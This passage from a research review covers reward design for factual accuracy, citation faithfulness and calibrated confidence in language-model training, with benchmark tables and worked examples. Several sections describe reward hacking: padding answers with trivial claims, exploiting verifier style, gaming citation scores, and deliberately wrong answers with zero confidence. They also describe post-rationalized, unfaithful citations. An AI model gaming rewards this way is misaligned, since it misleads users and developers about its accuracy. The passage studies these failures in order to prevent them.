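The longer answer scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.026, even though it contains ten unsupported claims. A developer who raises λ therefore accepts more errors in exchange for more facts. Amatya and colleagues point out that the first term also favors longer answers when precision is equal. An answer with one claim, which is supported, scores only 0.50 on this term, while an answer with fifty claims, all supported, scores 0.98.

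Neither of the first two terms measures whether the claims answer the question. In an early experiment at Meta, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but useless to anyone who wanted to know about Wildes. The third term is meant to lower the reward for such answers.

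Chen and colleagues at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of the reward. They first fine-tuned it on its own most accurate answers to 3,000 of the questions, then ran a variant of GRPO on the other 4,000. These are averages over six benchmarks, with the win rate measured against the untrained model:

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
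| None (untrained) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main published result is a hallucination rate 23.1 percentage points lower, with 23% more detail and no loss of helpfulness. It comes from the fourth row, where λ is 0, so the main model trained without the explicit detail term. The rate fell on all six benchmarks, by amounts ranging from 19 points on LongFact to 33 on Factory, a set of difficult, human-checked questions.

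The run with the highest precision also had the lowest win rate. On closer reading, the researchers found that its answers contained many general statements that were true but barely relevant to the question. Anyone who looked only at precision and detail would have picked this model.

The table also suggests that online training explains only part of the advantage over offline training. DPO reached almost the same precision as the main model, 67.8% against 68.1%. Online training on precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%, only moderately better than DPO's 37.8%, and adding the relevance term raised it to 54.4%. The DPO pairs contained no relevance judgment, and Meta did not report results for DPO with one included.

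*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a related problem in training a medical model. The penalty is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the total number of claims, so two wrong claims out of ten give a penalty of 0.2. The model can halve this by adding ten true but trivial statements, without correcting either error. To address this, *Baichuan-M3* weights claims by how substantive they are and adjusts the penalty according to how well the answer does its medical task.

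*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports a different shortcut in a customer-support agent that could search a knowledge base. When the reward combined precision with coverage of the needed facts, the agent nearly stopped searching. The researchers added a bonus of 0.2 × precision × the share of relevant sections that the agent retrieved. An agent that retrieves every relevant section gets a bonus of 0.18 if its answer is 90% precise and 0.10 if it is 50% precise. The bonus increased retrieval and modestly reduced hallucinations, but doubling its weight to 0.4 raised the hallucination rate to 30.7%.

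### No credit for an answer with an error

Chen and colleagues at Washington argue that partial credit causes much of this trouble, because it lets the policy make many small gains in score by changing style or adding safe statements. Their binary reward removes partial credit, so the answer about Turing would earn 0. If the policy corrected his birth year and nationality, the answer would earn 1, even though it would still place his death in New York. Under Meta's precision term, the same corrections would raise the score from 0.38 to 0.63.

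They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, two open reasoning models from Alibaba, using GRPO with eight answers per prompt. For comparison, they trained the same models with VeriScore as a continuous reward. The hallucination rate below is the percentage of incorrect claims on Biography (biographies of named people) and WildHallucinations (questions about a wide range of real people, places and things). AlpacaEval measures how often a language model judge prefers an answer to a competing one, with a correction for length.

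| Model and reward | Biography | WildHallucinations | Average | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 76.2 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 54.7 |
| Continuous | 51.7 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| Binary | 45.8 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 81.9 | 50.5 | 66.2 | 41.7 |
| Continuous | 61.1 | 32.6 | 46.9 | 38.4 |
| Binary | 46.5 | 28.9 | 37.7 | 43.0 |

The paper's introduction gives the fall from 76.2 to 45.8 as the result for long-form writing, but those figures are for Biography alone. The average fell from 61.9 to 37.5, the 39.3% relative reduction given in the abstract. The AlpacaEval changes are also relative. The −1.4% with the binary reward is a drop of 0.8 points, and the −22.8% with the continuous reward is a drop of 12.5 points.

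On the 8B model, the binary and continuous rewards reduced hallucination by similar amounts, with practically equal results on WildHallucinations. They differed mainly in their effect on AlpacaEval scores. On the 4B model, the binary reward reduced hallucination much more than the continuous reward did. It also raised the AlpacaEval score by 1.3 points, while the continuous reward lowered it by 3.3.

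The binary model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so nearly all the claims it dropped were wrong. This is a much better tradeoff than the one Wen and colleagues saw with offline fine-tuning.

Two details of the experiment favor the binary reward. The continuous baseline, as the researchers describe it, had no relevance term, and Meta's table shows that precision without relevance lowers the win rate. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about Meta's main model. The researchers also set a rule to stop training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, so they used the same tests to choose the models and to measure how much ability the models had kept.

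A further experiment compared the binary reward with three close relatives:

- Turning VeriScore into a pass or fail at 50% still left it sensitive to writing style.
- Scoring the share of claims that no document contradicts led the policy to write less relevant facts.
- Asking the same verifier for a rating from 0 to 10 let the policy exploit the verifier's taste in style.

All three did worse on AlpacaEval. Apparently a binary reward is not enough, and the verifier also has to judge the answer as a whole.

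### Invented details and short answers

The Washington verifier is explicitly instructed to give full marks to information that is missing from the documents, as long as nothing contradicts it. The documents will contradict many invented details about a famous person but may not contradict those about an obscure one, and a model is most likely to invent details about obscure people. Meta's reward treats invented details as unsupported even when nothing contradicts them, but it also penalizes true details that the search fails to find. A developer can measure how often the binary check misses invented details by adding some to correct answers and counting how many of those answers still score 1.

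The binary reward also favors shorter responses. Suppose each claim independently has a 98% chance of being correct, and the verifier catches every error.

- With 10 claims, the whole answer is correct 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).
- With 50 claims, it is correct 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

The policy can therefore more than double its expected reward by writing less, without learning anything about which claims are doubtful. By contrast, the expected score from Meta's precision term rises with the number of claims here, from about 0.89 for ten to 0.96 for fifty.

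The KL penalty keeps the binary policy from shortening its answers too much. In one experiment with β at 0.001, the policy learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and AlpacaEval fell. This did not happen at 0.003. Going from fifty claims to ten raises the expected reward by 0.45, which can offset a KL divergence of about 450 at the lower β but only 150 at the higher one. Yet the published Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 successfully, so the right value has to come from trial runs with the model being trained. The penalty also discourages useful changes, such as removing false claims.

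A binary reward is also harder for less accurate models to learn from. At 70% accuracy per claim, a ten-claim answer is fully correct only 3% of the time. In about 80% of groups of eight, all the answers would then earn 0, which would give GRPO no training signal. The lenient verifier makes this less severe, but only by passing some of the errors. A continuous reward can still distinguish an answer with two errors from one with six.

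### Results from other teams

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with both kinds of reward and tested them on five benchmarks. Their VeriScore, where higher is better, combines precision with the number of supported claims, up to an expected number for the topic.

| Model | Untrained | Continuous reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
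| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Llama improved by more than 6 points with either reward, while the two smaller Qwen models barely changed. This is hard to reconcile with what the Washington team found using the same two Qwen models. On Biography, the Washington team reported 30 points less hallucination for Qwen3-8B, but Luo and colleagues found a change from 39.9 to 40.1.

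The different measures can't easily explain the difference in results, because a score that combines precision and detail should also rise if a policy keeps its correct claims and drops half of the rest. But the training questions and the checkers also differed, and Luo and colleagues may have spent less effort tuning these rewards because they ran them as baselines for their own method. The size of the gain on Qwen3 remains in doubt until someone runs both rewards with the same questions, settings and checker.

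Amatya and colleagues tested the Meta reward but not the binary one. They trained for 400 steps, a tenth of the published number, and updated only a small set of added weights. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on AlpacaFact, a set of factual requests from users. The number of supported claims fell by about a tenth on both. They present this as a result about the shorter run, so larger gains with full training remain possible.

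Their objection to the measure itself is harder to dismiss. They found supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt in 36% of the biographies from their version of the Meta model. When they removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers. VeriScore doesn't check relevance, so the immigration-law facts in the Wildes answer would raise a model's score in the final test, just as they did in training.

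All these results also depend on automatic checkers. Chen and colleagues at Meta did not have people verify the answers, citing an estimated cost of $4 each.

### Rewards for single claims and reasoning steps

Both Chen rewards give the whole answer a single number, even when it mixes true and false sentences. Wen and colleagues instead attach a reward to each claim. The policy splits its own answer into claims, compares each with passages from Wikipedia, and labels it correct, hedged correct, vague, hedged wrong, or wrong. It also rates how informative each claim is, from 1 to 5. A matching program then finds where the claim appears in the answer and places the reward on its last token. True claims get a positive reward and false or unverifiable ones a negative reward, with more weight on important claims. Each sentence also gets a separate reward for informativeness, which discourages the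 policy from refusing to answer or saying almost nothing.

They trained with PPO on 10,000 questions that require combining several facts, and a larger model judged the results. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy over three datasets rose from 63.9% to 68.6%. In biographies, which were not part of the training, correct facts fell slightly, from 17.6 to 17.3, and wrong facts fell from 12.5 to 11.0. Some of the improvement came from the models declining more prompts. Llama answered 79% of the biography prompts, down from 84%, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 59%, down from 73%.

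To test whether finer rewards helped, Wen and colleagues gave the same feedback at three levels. Llama's average accuracy was 64.7% with one reward per answer, 66.9% with one per sentence and 68.6% with one per claim. Qwen's results followed the same order, with smaller differences. Having the policy judge itself removes the need for another model, but the policy can also approve its own mistakes, as the researchers acknowledge. But when a fixed outside judge, Qwen2.5-7B, scored Llama's answers instead, Llama's biographies shrank to 6.8 correct facts.

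Li and Ng apply a similar idea to the text that reasoning models write before the answer. They split this text into sentences and use a small verifier to compare each one with Wikipedia passages collected for the question. A sentence scores +1 if the passages imply it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait, let me think". The total reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

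Suppose the reasoning has four sentences that score +1, +1, 0 and −1, and the final answer is correct. The total is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. GRPO compares this with the other answers in the group, and suppose the resulting advantage is +0.8. Li and Ng then adjust it sentence by sentence:

| Sentence | Advantage if the answer got +0.8 | Advantage if the answer got −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the passages | +0.8 | +0.8 |
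| Neutral | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Contradicted | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Training thus discourages false steps and encourages true ones, whether or not the final answer is right. Rewarding true steps also helps when every answer in the group is wrong. A right-or-wrong reward would then make all the advantages zero, but the answers can still differ in how many of their steps are true.

Li and Ng trained on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions with Wikipedia evidence. The first three columns show scores on the hallucination benchmarks described earlier, and the last shows scores on 500 mathematics problems. Higher scores are better in every column.

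| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

These gains are large, but the table compares trained models with untrained ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the step rewards. Any training on these questions might have helped. All three models also started below the 50% that guessing would score on HaluEval-QA, and simply learning to reply in the expected format could have raised that score. Li and Ng also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with ordinary GRPO on the same data, and the step-level method did better on both HaluEval-QA and mathematics in their training curves. This comparison is better evidence for the step rewards,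 though it covers one model and two benchmarks. HaluEval-QA accuracy improved as the number of factual training questions rose to 2,000, but results with 4,000 and 8,000 were mediocre.

Verifiers also make mistakes on single steps, and a wrong verdict here reverses the training signal for a whole sentence. *FARCA* (2026) addresses this by weighting the score of each fact in the reasoning by an estimate of reliability before averaging the scores.

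Luo and colleagues use step-level checks for fine-tuning rather than as a reward. They checked each reasoning step with VeriScore, labeled the steps reliable or unreliable, and had GPT-5 rewrite the final answers using only the reliable ones. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised accuracy from 68% to 80%. They then fine-tuned models to produce both the labels and the rewritten answers. A doubtful fact may still appear in the reasoning, but the model learns to leave it out of the answer. Qwen3-8B reached an average VeriScore of 69.1 and Llama-3.1-8B reached 71.8, each more than 3 points above the better of the two reinforcement learning baselines.

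## Rewarding citations and testing whether they are faithful

In 2021 OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited what it found, using rewards based on people's comparisons of answers. In 2022 DeepMind's GopherCite backed its answers with verbatim quotations, and in 2023 the ALCE benchmark made it possible to score citations automatically. Developers can now use these scores as rewards in training.

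### A reward for each claim

In *DR Tulu* (2026, first posted in November 2025), Shao, Asai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to research questions online and write long answers with citations. The model can search the web, open pages and look up passages in scientific papers. Every result has an ID, and the model attaches that ID to the exact words the result is supposed to support. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 examples, most of them written by GPT-5, and then trained it with GRPO.

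The main reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to the particular question, which a judge model scores. The citation reward is a separate term:

1. A program extracts the claims from the answer, along with the IDs cited for each.
2. It calculates the share of cited IDs that match something the search returned. An invented ID lowers this share.
3. For each cited claim, the judge reads all the cited text together and scores its support as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none). If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. The claim scores 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. This score is the claim's recall, r.
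4. The judge also marks the cited text as relevant to the claim (1) or irrelevant (0). Uncited claims automatically get 1. This is the claim's precision, p.
5. The two scores combine into an F1 score, 2rp/(r + p), which is 0 if either is 0. The program averages F1 over all the claims.

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of valid IDs

Suppose an answer about the Alder Street bridge makes four claims, and all its IDs are valid.

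| Claim | Cited text | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1932 | Gives 1932 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It is the oldest bridge in the county | Calls it one of the oldest | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| It cost $90,000 | Describes the bridge but gives no cost | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It carries 8,000 cars a day | None, though the claim needs a source | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average recall is 1.5/4 = 0.375. The average F1 is slightly higher, 0.42, because partial support counts for 0.67 instead of 0.5. The citation reward is 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 = 0.65. Most of that is the 0.4 for valid IDs, which an answer would earn even if its citations supported nothing.

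### What changed in training

Shao and colleagues measured citations on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature. Reinforcement learning raised citation precision from 65.3% to 90.5% and recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. The judge was a Gemini model in this test and GPT-4.1-mini in training, so the gain probably doesn't depend on the quirks of one judge.

The citation reward's contribution to it is less clear, because the rubric, search and citation rewards all acted at once. Shao and colleagues tested the citation reward by splitting a training run at step 650 and continuing to step 1,300 both with and without it. The average over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. On ScholarQA-CS2, where citation precision and recall make up half of the score, the results were 86.4 and 86.7. Keeping the reward on for those 650 steps therefore made no visible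 difference.

In the main run, they also turned the citation reward off after step 650 because it had stopped improving and the calls to the judge made training much slower. Citation performance later dropped, so they turned the reward back on from step 3,350 until training ended at step 4,000. This suggests that a policy can keep citing well for a long time without the reward, but not indefinitely. They didn't train a model entirely without the reward, so we don't know how much it contributed to the 25-point gain in precision.

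### Raising the score without citing better

The formula also shows how a policy could game the reward. Each row below makes one change to the answer about the bridge.

| Change | Average F1 | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Delete the two claims that scored 0 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Add four claims so obvious that they need no source | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Cite every retrieved page for every claim | 1.00 | 1.00 |

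Deleting false claims improves an answer, but the policy gets just as much reward for deleting true claims that are hard to source, so it can learn to write only about what is easy to cite. The rubric reward counteracts this because it is lower for answers that omit important content.

The last row assumes that the retrieved pages together support all four claims. The judge checks the relevance of the combined text, so adding more pages to a citation doesn't lower the reward, although a reader would have to search through all of them. DR Tulu doesn't seem to add pages to this extent. Its answers on ScholarQA-CS2 average 36 citations, compared with 80 for OpenAI's Deep Research.

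A policy can also copy the source word for word, which guarantees that the source supports the answer. To discourage this, Shao and colleagues have a language model compare the sampled answers during training and add new criteria to the rubric, including negative ones that penalize tricks such as copying.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *RSAT*, charge for excess citations directly. They trained six small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to answer questions about tables and cite the cells that support each step of the reasoning. The reward is

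answer score + 0.3 × valid cells + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × parsimony

where the answer score measures word overlap with the reference answer, and valid cells is the share of cited cells that exist in the table. Support is the probability, according to a small entailment model, that the cited cells imply the step. Parsimony is 1 for a step that cites up to three cells, then falls by 0.2 for each further cell, reaching 0 at eight. Output in the wrong format loses a point.

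For a question about concert tour dates, the fine-tuned 7B model cited 15 cells in a single step, but after reinforcement learning it cited one cell per step. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy removed the parsimony term, the two largest models typically cited five or six cells per step instead of one or two.

Average support over the six models rose from 0.22 after fine-tuning to 0.83 after reinforcement learning. Removing the support term from the reward lowered support from 0.98 to 0.12 in the 7B Qwen model and from 0.97 to 0.03 in the 8B Llama model, so rewarding valid cells and short citations was not enough to keep support high. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy call this measure faithfulness, but it measures citation correctness, which is whether the cited cells support the step.

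The same entailment model scored the answers in training and in the final test, so the policy may have learned to exploit that model. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy agree that people need to check the citations, but they argue that the collapse without the support term counts against such exploitation. However, exploitation would also explain the collapse, because without the support term the policy never trains on the entailment model's scores.

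Some of the trained models wrote only one reasoning step per answer. Support is averaged over steps, so this term does not penalize a policy for leaving steps out.

### Judges that reject good citations

A citation reward also depends on a judge that can recognize when a source supports a claim. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on excerpts from computer science papers and the works those papers cited. The model never accepted a wrong citation, but it accepted only 16–17% of the correct ones when it read the abstract of the cited work, and 36–38% when it read the full text. Small differences in terminology could make it reject a correct source.

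With a judge like this, a correct citation for a technical claim would often earn 0, so the policy would get more reward by staying close to the source's wording or by avoiding technical claims. The problem may be smaller with a newer model than GPT-4o, and with DR Tulu's judge, which has an easier task because it reads the specific passage cited. A developer can check before training by giving the judge a few hundred citations that experts have already approved and counting how many it rejects.

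Citations can also be rewarded without a judge. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid the citation in a passage from a published paper and had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model search for the missing work. The reward was 1 if the model chose the paper that the author had cited and 0 otherwise. Training with GRPO on only 350 passages raised accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8% on 299 passages from later papers. A baseline that submitted the top search result for the passage's first eight content words scored 35.5%. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 72.0% without this training.

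The model can't invent a reference because it can choose only papers that the search returned. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the paper supports the passage, and a different paper that would serve equally well earns no reward. Such papers are common. In the *CiteGuard* experiments, one agent found the author's own choice 59.7% of the time, but when its suggestions were compared with a wider set of citations that people considered appropriate, they matched 71.6% of the time.

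### Removing the cited text

A support judge can't detect when a correct citation is unfaithful, for example when the model recalled the bridge's date from training and then attached a page that supports it.

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) proposes a reward based on the model's own probabilities instead of a judge's opinion. The model answers a question about a document and cites sentences from it. The probability of the same answer is then recalculated twice, first with the cited sentences deleted and then with only those sentences left. A citation is good if the answer becomes much less probable in the first case and stays probable in the second.

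For example, suppose the model gives the answer a probability of 60% with the full document.

- If deleting the cited sentence lowers this to 3%, the natural logarithm of the probability falls by 3.0, and the citation earns a high reward.
- If the model already knew the date, the probability might fall only to 55%. The logarithm then falls by 0.09, and the citation earns almost nothing.

This comes closer to testing faithfulness because it changes the source and measures the effect on the model. A support judge would score both citations the same because it only compares two pieces of text.

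The measure can still be wrong. If another sentence in the document also gives the date, deleting the cited one may hardly change the probability, even if the model relied on it. A policy could also increase the drop by citing long stretches of the document, so this reward needs a limit on length too. A large drop shows that the answer depends on the cited text, but the model may still have misread it.

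### Citing during or after writing

A system can add citations as it writes or attach them to a finished draft. Citations attached afterwards can be faithful if the model wrote the draft from retrieved documents, because a second pass may correctly identify the one it used. If the model wrote from memory, a second pass can still find documents that support the draft, but citing them wouldn't be faithful because the model didn't use them.

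*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares four generation-time methods with four post-hoc methods on four datasets. Nearly all the methods use Llama-3.1-8B. Correctness combines precision and recall against the citations that each dataset lists as correct. Coverage is the share of those citations that appear in the answer.

| Dataset | Correctness, during | Correctness, after | Coverage, during | Coverage, after |
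|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 21% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 12% | 12% | 65% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 27% | 26% | 97% | 99% |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 94% | 75% | 27% | 74% |

Citing after writing did much better on ALCE, while citing during writing was more accurate on FEVER. Two human raters slightly preferred the methods that cite afterwards. They found every claim properly supported in 78% of those methods' answers, compared with 69% for citing during writing. They found fabricated or wrong sources in 37% of answers that cited afterwards and 41% of those that cited during writing.

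The coverage figures are hard to interpret. Coverage, as defined, seems identical to recall, but a recall of 27% would put the combined score on FEVER at 43% at most, far below the reported 94%. The two groups also used different methods, so timing may not explain the differences. In some cases, giving the model retrieved documents mattered more than timing. When the model cited during writing, retrieved documents raised correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77%.

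Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy concluded the opposite, that citing afterwards "collapses". In their test, only 12.7% of second-pass outputs were in the required format, compared with 99.3% for the trained models. Most of the failures were empty or used the wrong format. This shows that small untrained models struggle with a two-pass task, but it is weak evidence about whether citations added afterwards are accurate.

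None of these comparisons measured faithfulness. A model that cites as it writes can also compute its answer first and then select a passage that looks suitable.

### Moving a citation with four words

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) named this behavior post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, and designed a test for it. They ran the test on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, using questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it in September 2026 with smaller open models and an added control. Their version works like this:

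1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program copies four consecutive words from one sentence of the answer and adds them to the end of a passage that the sentence didn't cite. It chooses the four-word run with the most characters.
3. The model answers again from the altered passages, with the same prompt and no randomness.
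4. The program finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original one and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode that mentioned neither the actor nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

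The original study reported how often the model cited the altered passage. That figure could mislead if the model would sometimes have cited the passage anyway, so Khan and Bhuyan also ran the test without the planted words and subtracted the result:

effect of planting = rate with the words planted − rate without them

They tried three places for the words, and the control mattered for only one:

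- In a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, the control rate is zero by construction. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the model repeats its original answer. This is the main test.
- In a passage from an unrelated question, swapped in for one of the five, the control rate was 0.2%, or 17 of 7,625 cases.
- In a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, the altered passage appeared somewhere in the new answer 79–90% of the time. This looks like massive post-rationalization, but without the planted words the rate was 100%, because the program had selected passages that the answer already cited.

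In the third case, the planted words did move the matching sentence's citation to the altered passage 11–20% of the time.

Khan and Bhuyan also dropped a filter used in the original study, which counted a case only if the planted words appeared in the new answer. The same four words reappeared in 60–74% of answers even with nothing planted, because the model tends to repeat itself.

### Three agents trained for correct answers

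Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment mainly to find out whether RLVR makes citations more faithful. They tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which their developers had all trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows the share of cited sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage in the main test.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
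|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (information-seeking questions) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (questions about web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The untrained model moved about one citation in seven on Natural Questions and HAGRID but far fewer on RAGTruth, so a rate measured on one dataset may not hold on another.

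None of the agents improved reliably on the original model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3.0 percentage points worse (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8). Khan and Bhuyan calculate that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, which is large compared with these rates. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the interval runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse, so training could have cut the rate nearly in half without the study detecting it. The RAGTruth results are more precise and rule out an improvement of more than 0.7 points for any agent.

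The lack of improvement is unsurprising, because the developers rewarded correct final answers and, for R-Search, steps of the search, but did not penalize wrong citations. The result therefore doesn't show whether a reward that scores citations, like DR Tulu's, would help. Testing that would require running the same probe on a model before and after training with a citation reward.

The comparison has other limits. All four models share the same 7-billion-parameter base. The agents normally search for themselves over several turns, but here they had to answer from five fixed passages, which may be why they often declined to answer. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the test covered different questions for different models. The agents had also trained on search data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of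 reinforcement learning from that of the data.

The probe can also flag faithful citations and miss unfaithful ones. Once the program has added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the episode summary, the passage contains part of the answer, and a model told to answer only from the passages could reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check the flagged cases by hand. A citation that stays the same is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model that answered from memory may still cite the original passage as the best match.

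Khan and Bhuyan suggest, but have not tried, using the probe in training, with a penalty whenever the citation follows the planted words. The penalty would need no judge, since the program only compares strings. Their probe always puts the words at the end of a passage, so a policy could avoid the penalty by ignoring the ends of passages. Placing the words at random positions would make this harder.

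### When the source is wrong

If the town's website gives the wrong date for the bridge, an answer that repeats that date and cites the website gets full marks for support. It also scores well on SelfCite's measure if the model took the date from that page. An answer that gives the right date with the same citation gets 0 for support.

The reward therefore trains the policy to repeat the website's mistake. Finding a second page may help, but only if it didn't copy the date from the first.

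A high citation score shows that the cited sources support the claims. If 5% of the relevant statements in those sources are false, a policy that reports them perfectly will still get 5% of its claims wrong. To measure this error, a developer can check a sample of claims with full citation scores against references that the policy could not search.

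## Rewarding honest confidence

A citation lets a reader check a claim, but it doesn't show how often the policy gets such claims wrong. A stated probability can show this if training rewards the policy for stating it honestly. In most of the methods below, the policy writes an answer followed by a number, such as "1932, 60%", and the reward depends on both. A verifier has to mark the answer right or wrong, so the training questions usually have short reference answers.

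### A reward that peaks at the true probability

The reward for stated confidence should be a proper scoring rule, to encourage honesty. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the policy then gets the best average score by giving 60% as its confidence.

Some rules look sensible but fail this test. Zou, Yao and Khalil (2025), in *Thinking, Faithful and Stable*, include this term in their reward, where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

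(2 × correct − 1) × (2 × confidence − 1)

The reward favors confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, but it has two flaws. It encourages overconfidence, because an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average if the policy reports 60% confidence and 0.20 if it reports 100%. It also gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence a reward of 1, as much as a right answer with 100%. The ECE of a small model with 0.6 billion parameters still fell from 0.42 to 0.19 on 100 test problems. The model trained on only 100 problems, though, which may be too few for a policy to learn to exploit either flaw.

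In July 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, from the usual reward for a right answer:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

With confidence q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, this gives:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
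|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

More generally, if the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)²

The policy loses (p − q)² in expected reward by misstating its confidence, so it does best by stating q = p, which leaves an expected reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the policy also does best by giving its most likely answer. An answer honestly stated at 60% confidence has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one honestly stated at 30%.

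This doesn't require anyone to know p, only a verifier that checks whether each answer is right. Over many questions on which the policy is right 60% of the time, samples with a stated confidence of 60% will receive a higher average reward than samples with a stated confidence of 90%, so the updates will make 60% more common.

### When a wrong answer earns more

A proper scoring rule can still harm a policy's accuracy. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the actual outcome, is proper, like the Brier score. If it replaces the Brier score in the RLCR reward, the reward becomes 1 + ln(q) for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

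An answer with an honest 60% confidence then earns 0.49 if it is right and −0.92 if it is wrong, or about −0.07 on average. If the policy instead gives a deliberately wrong answer and states 0% confidence, it earns ln(1) = 0, which is more than the honest answer earns on average.

The two rules penalize honest doubt by different amounts. Here, the point for a right answer adds 0.60 to the reward on average. The Brier score subtracts 0.24 on average, while log loss subtracts 0.67. With log loss, an honest attempt has a positive average reward only if its chance of being right is above about 65%.

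Training on calibration alone has the same problem even with the Brier score. An answer given with an honest 60% confidence would score −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. They write a reward as two functions of the stated confidence c: f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. The reward has to meet three conditions:

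- Interpretability: f rises with confidence and g falls, so confidence helps when the answer is right and hurts when it is wrong.
- Proper scoring: the average reward is highest when c equals the true probability.
- Best effort: the average reward for an honest answer rises with its probability of being right, so a better answer always earns more.

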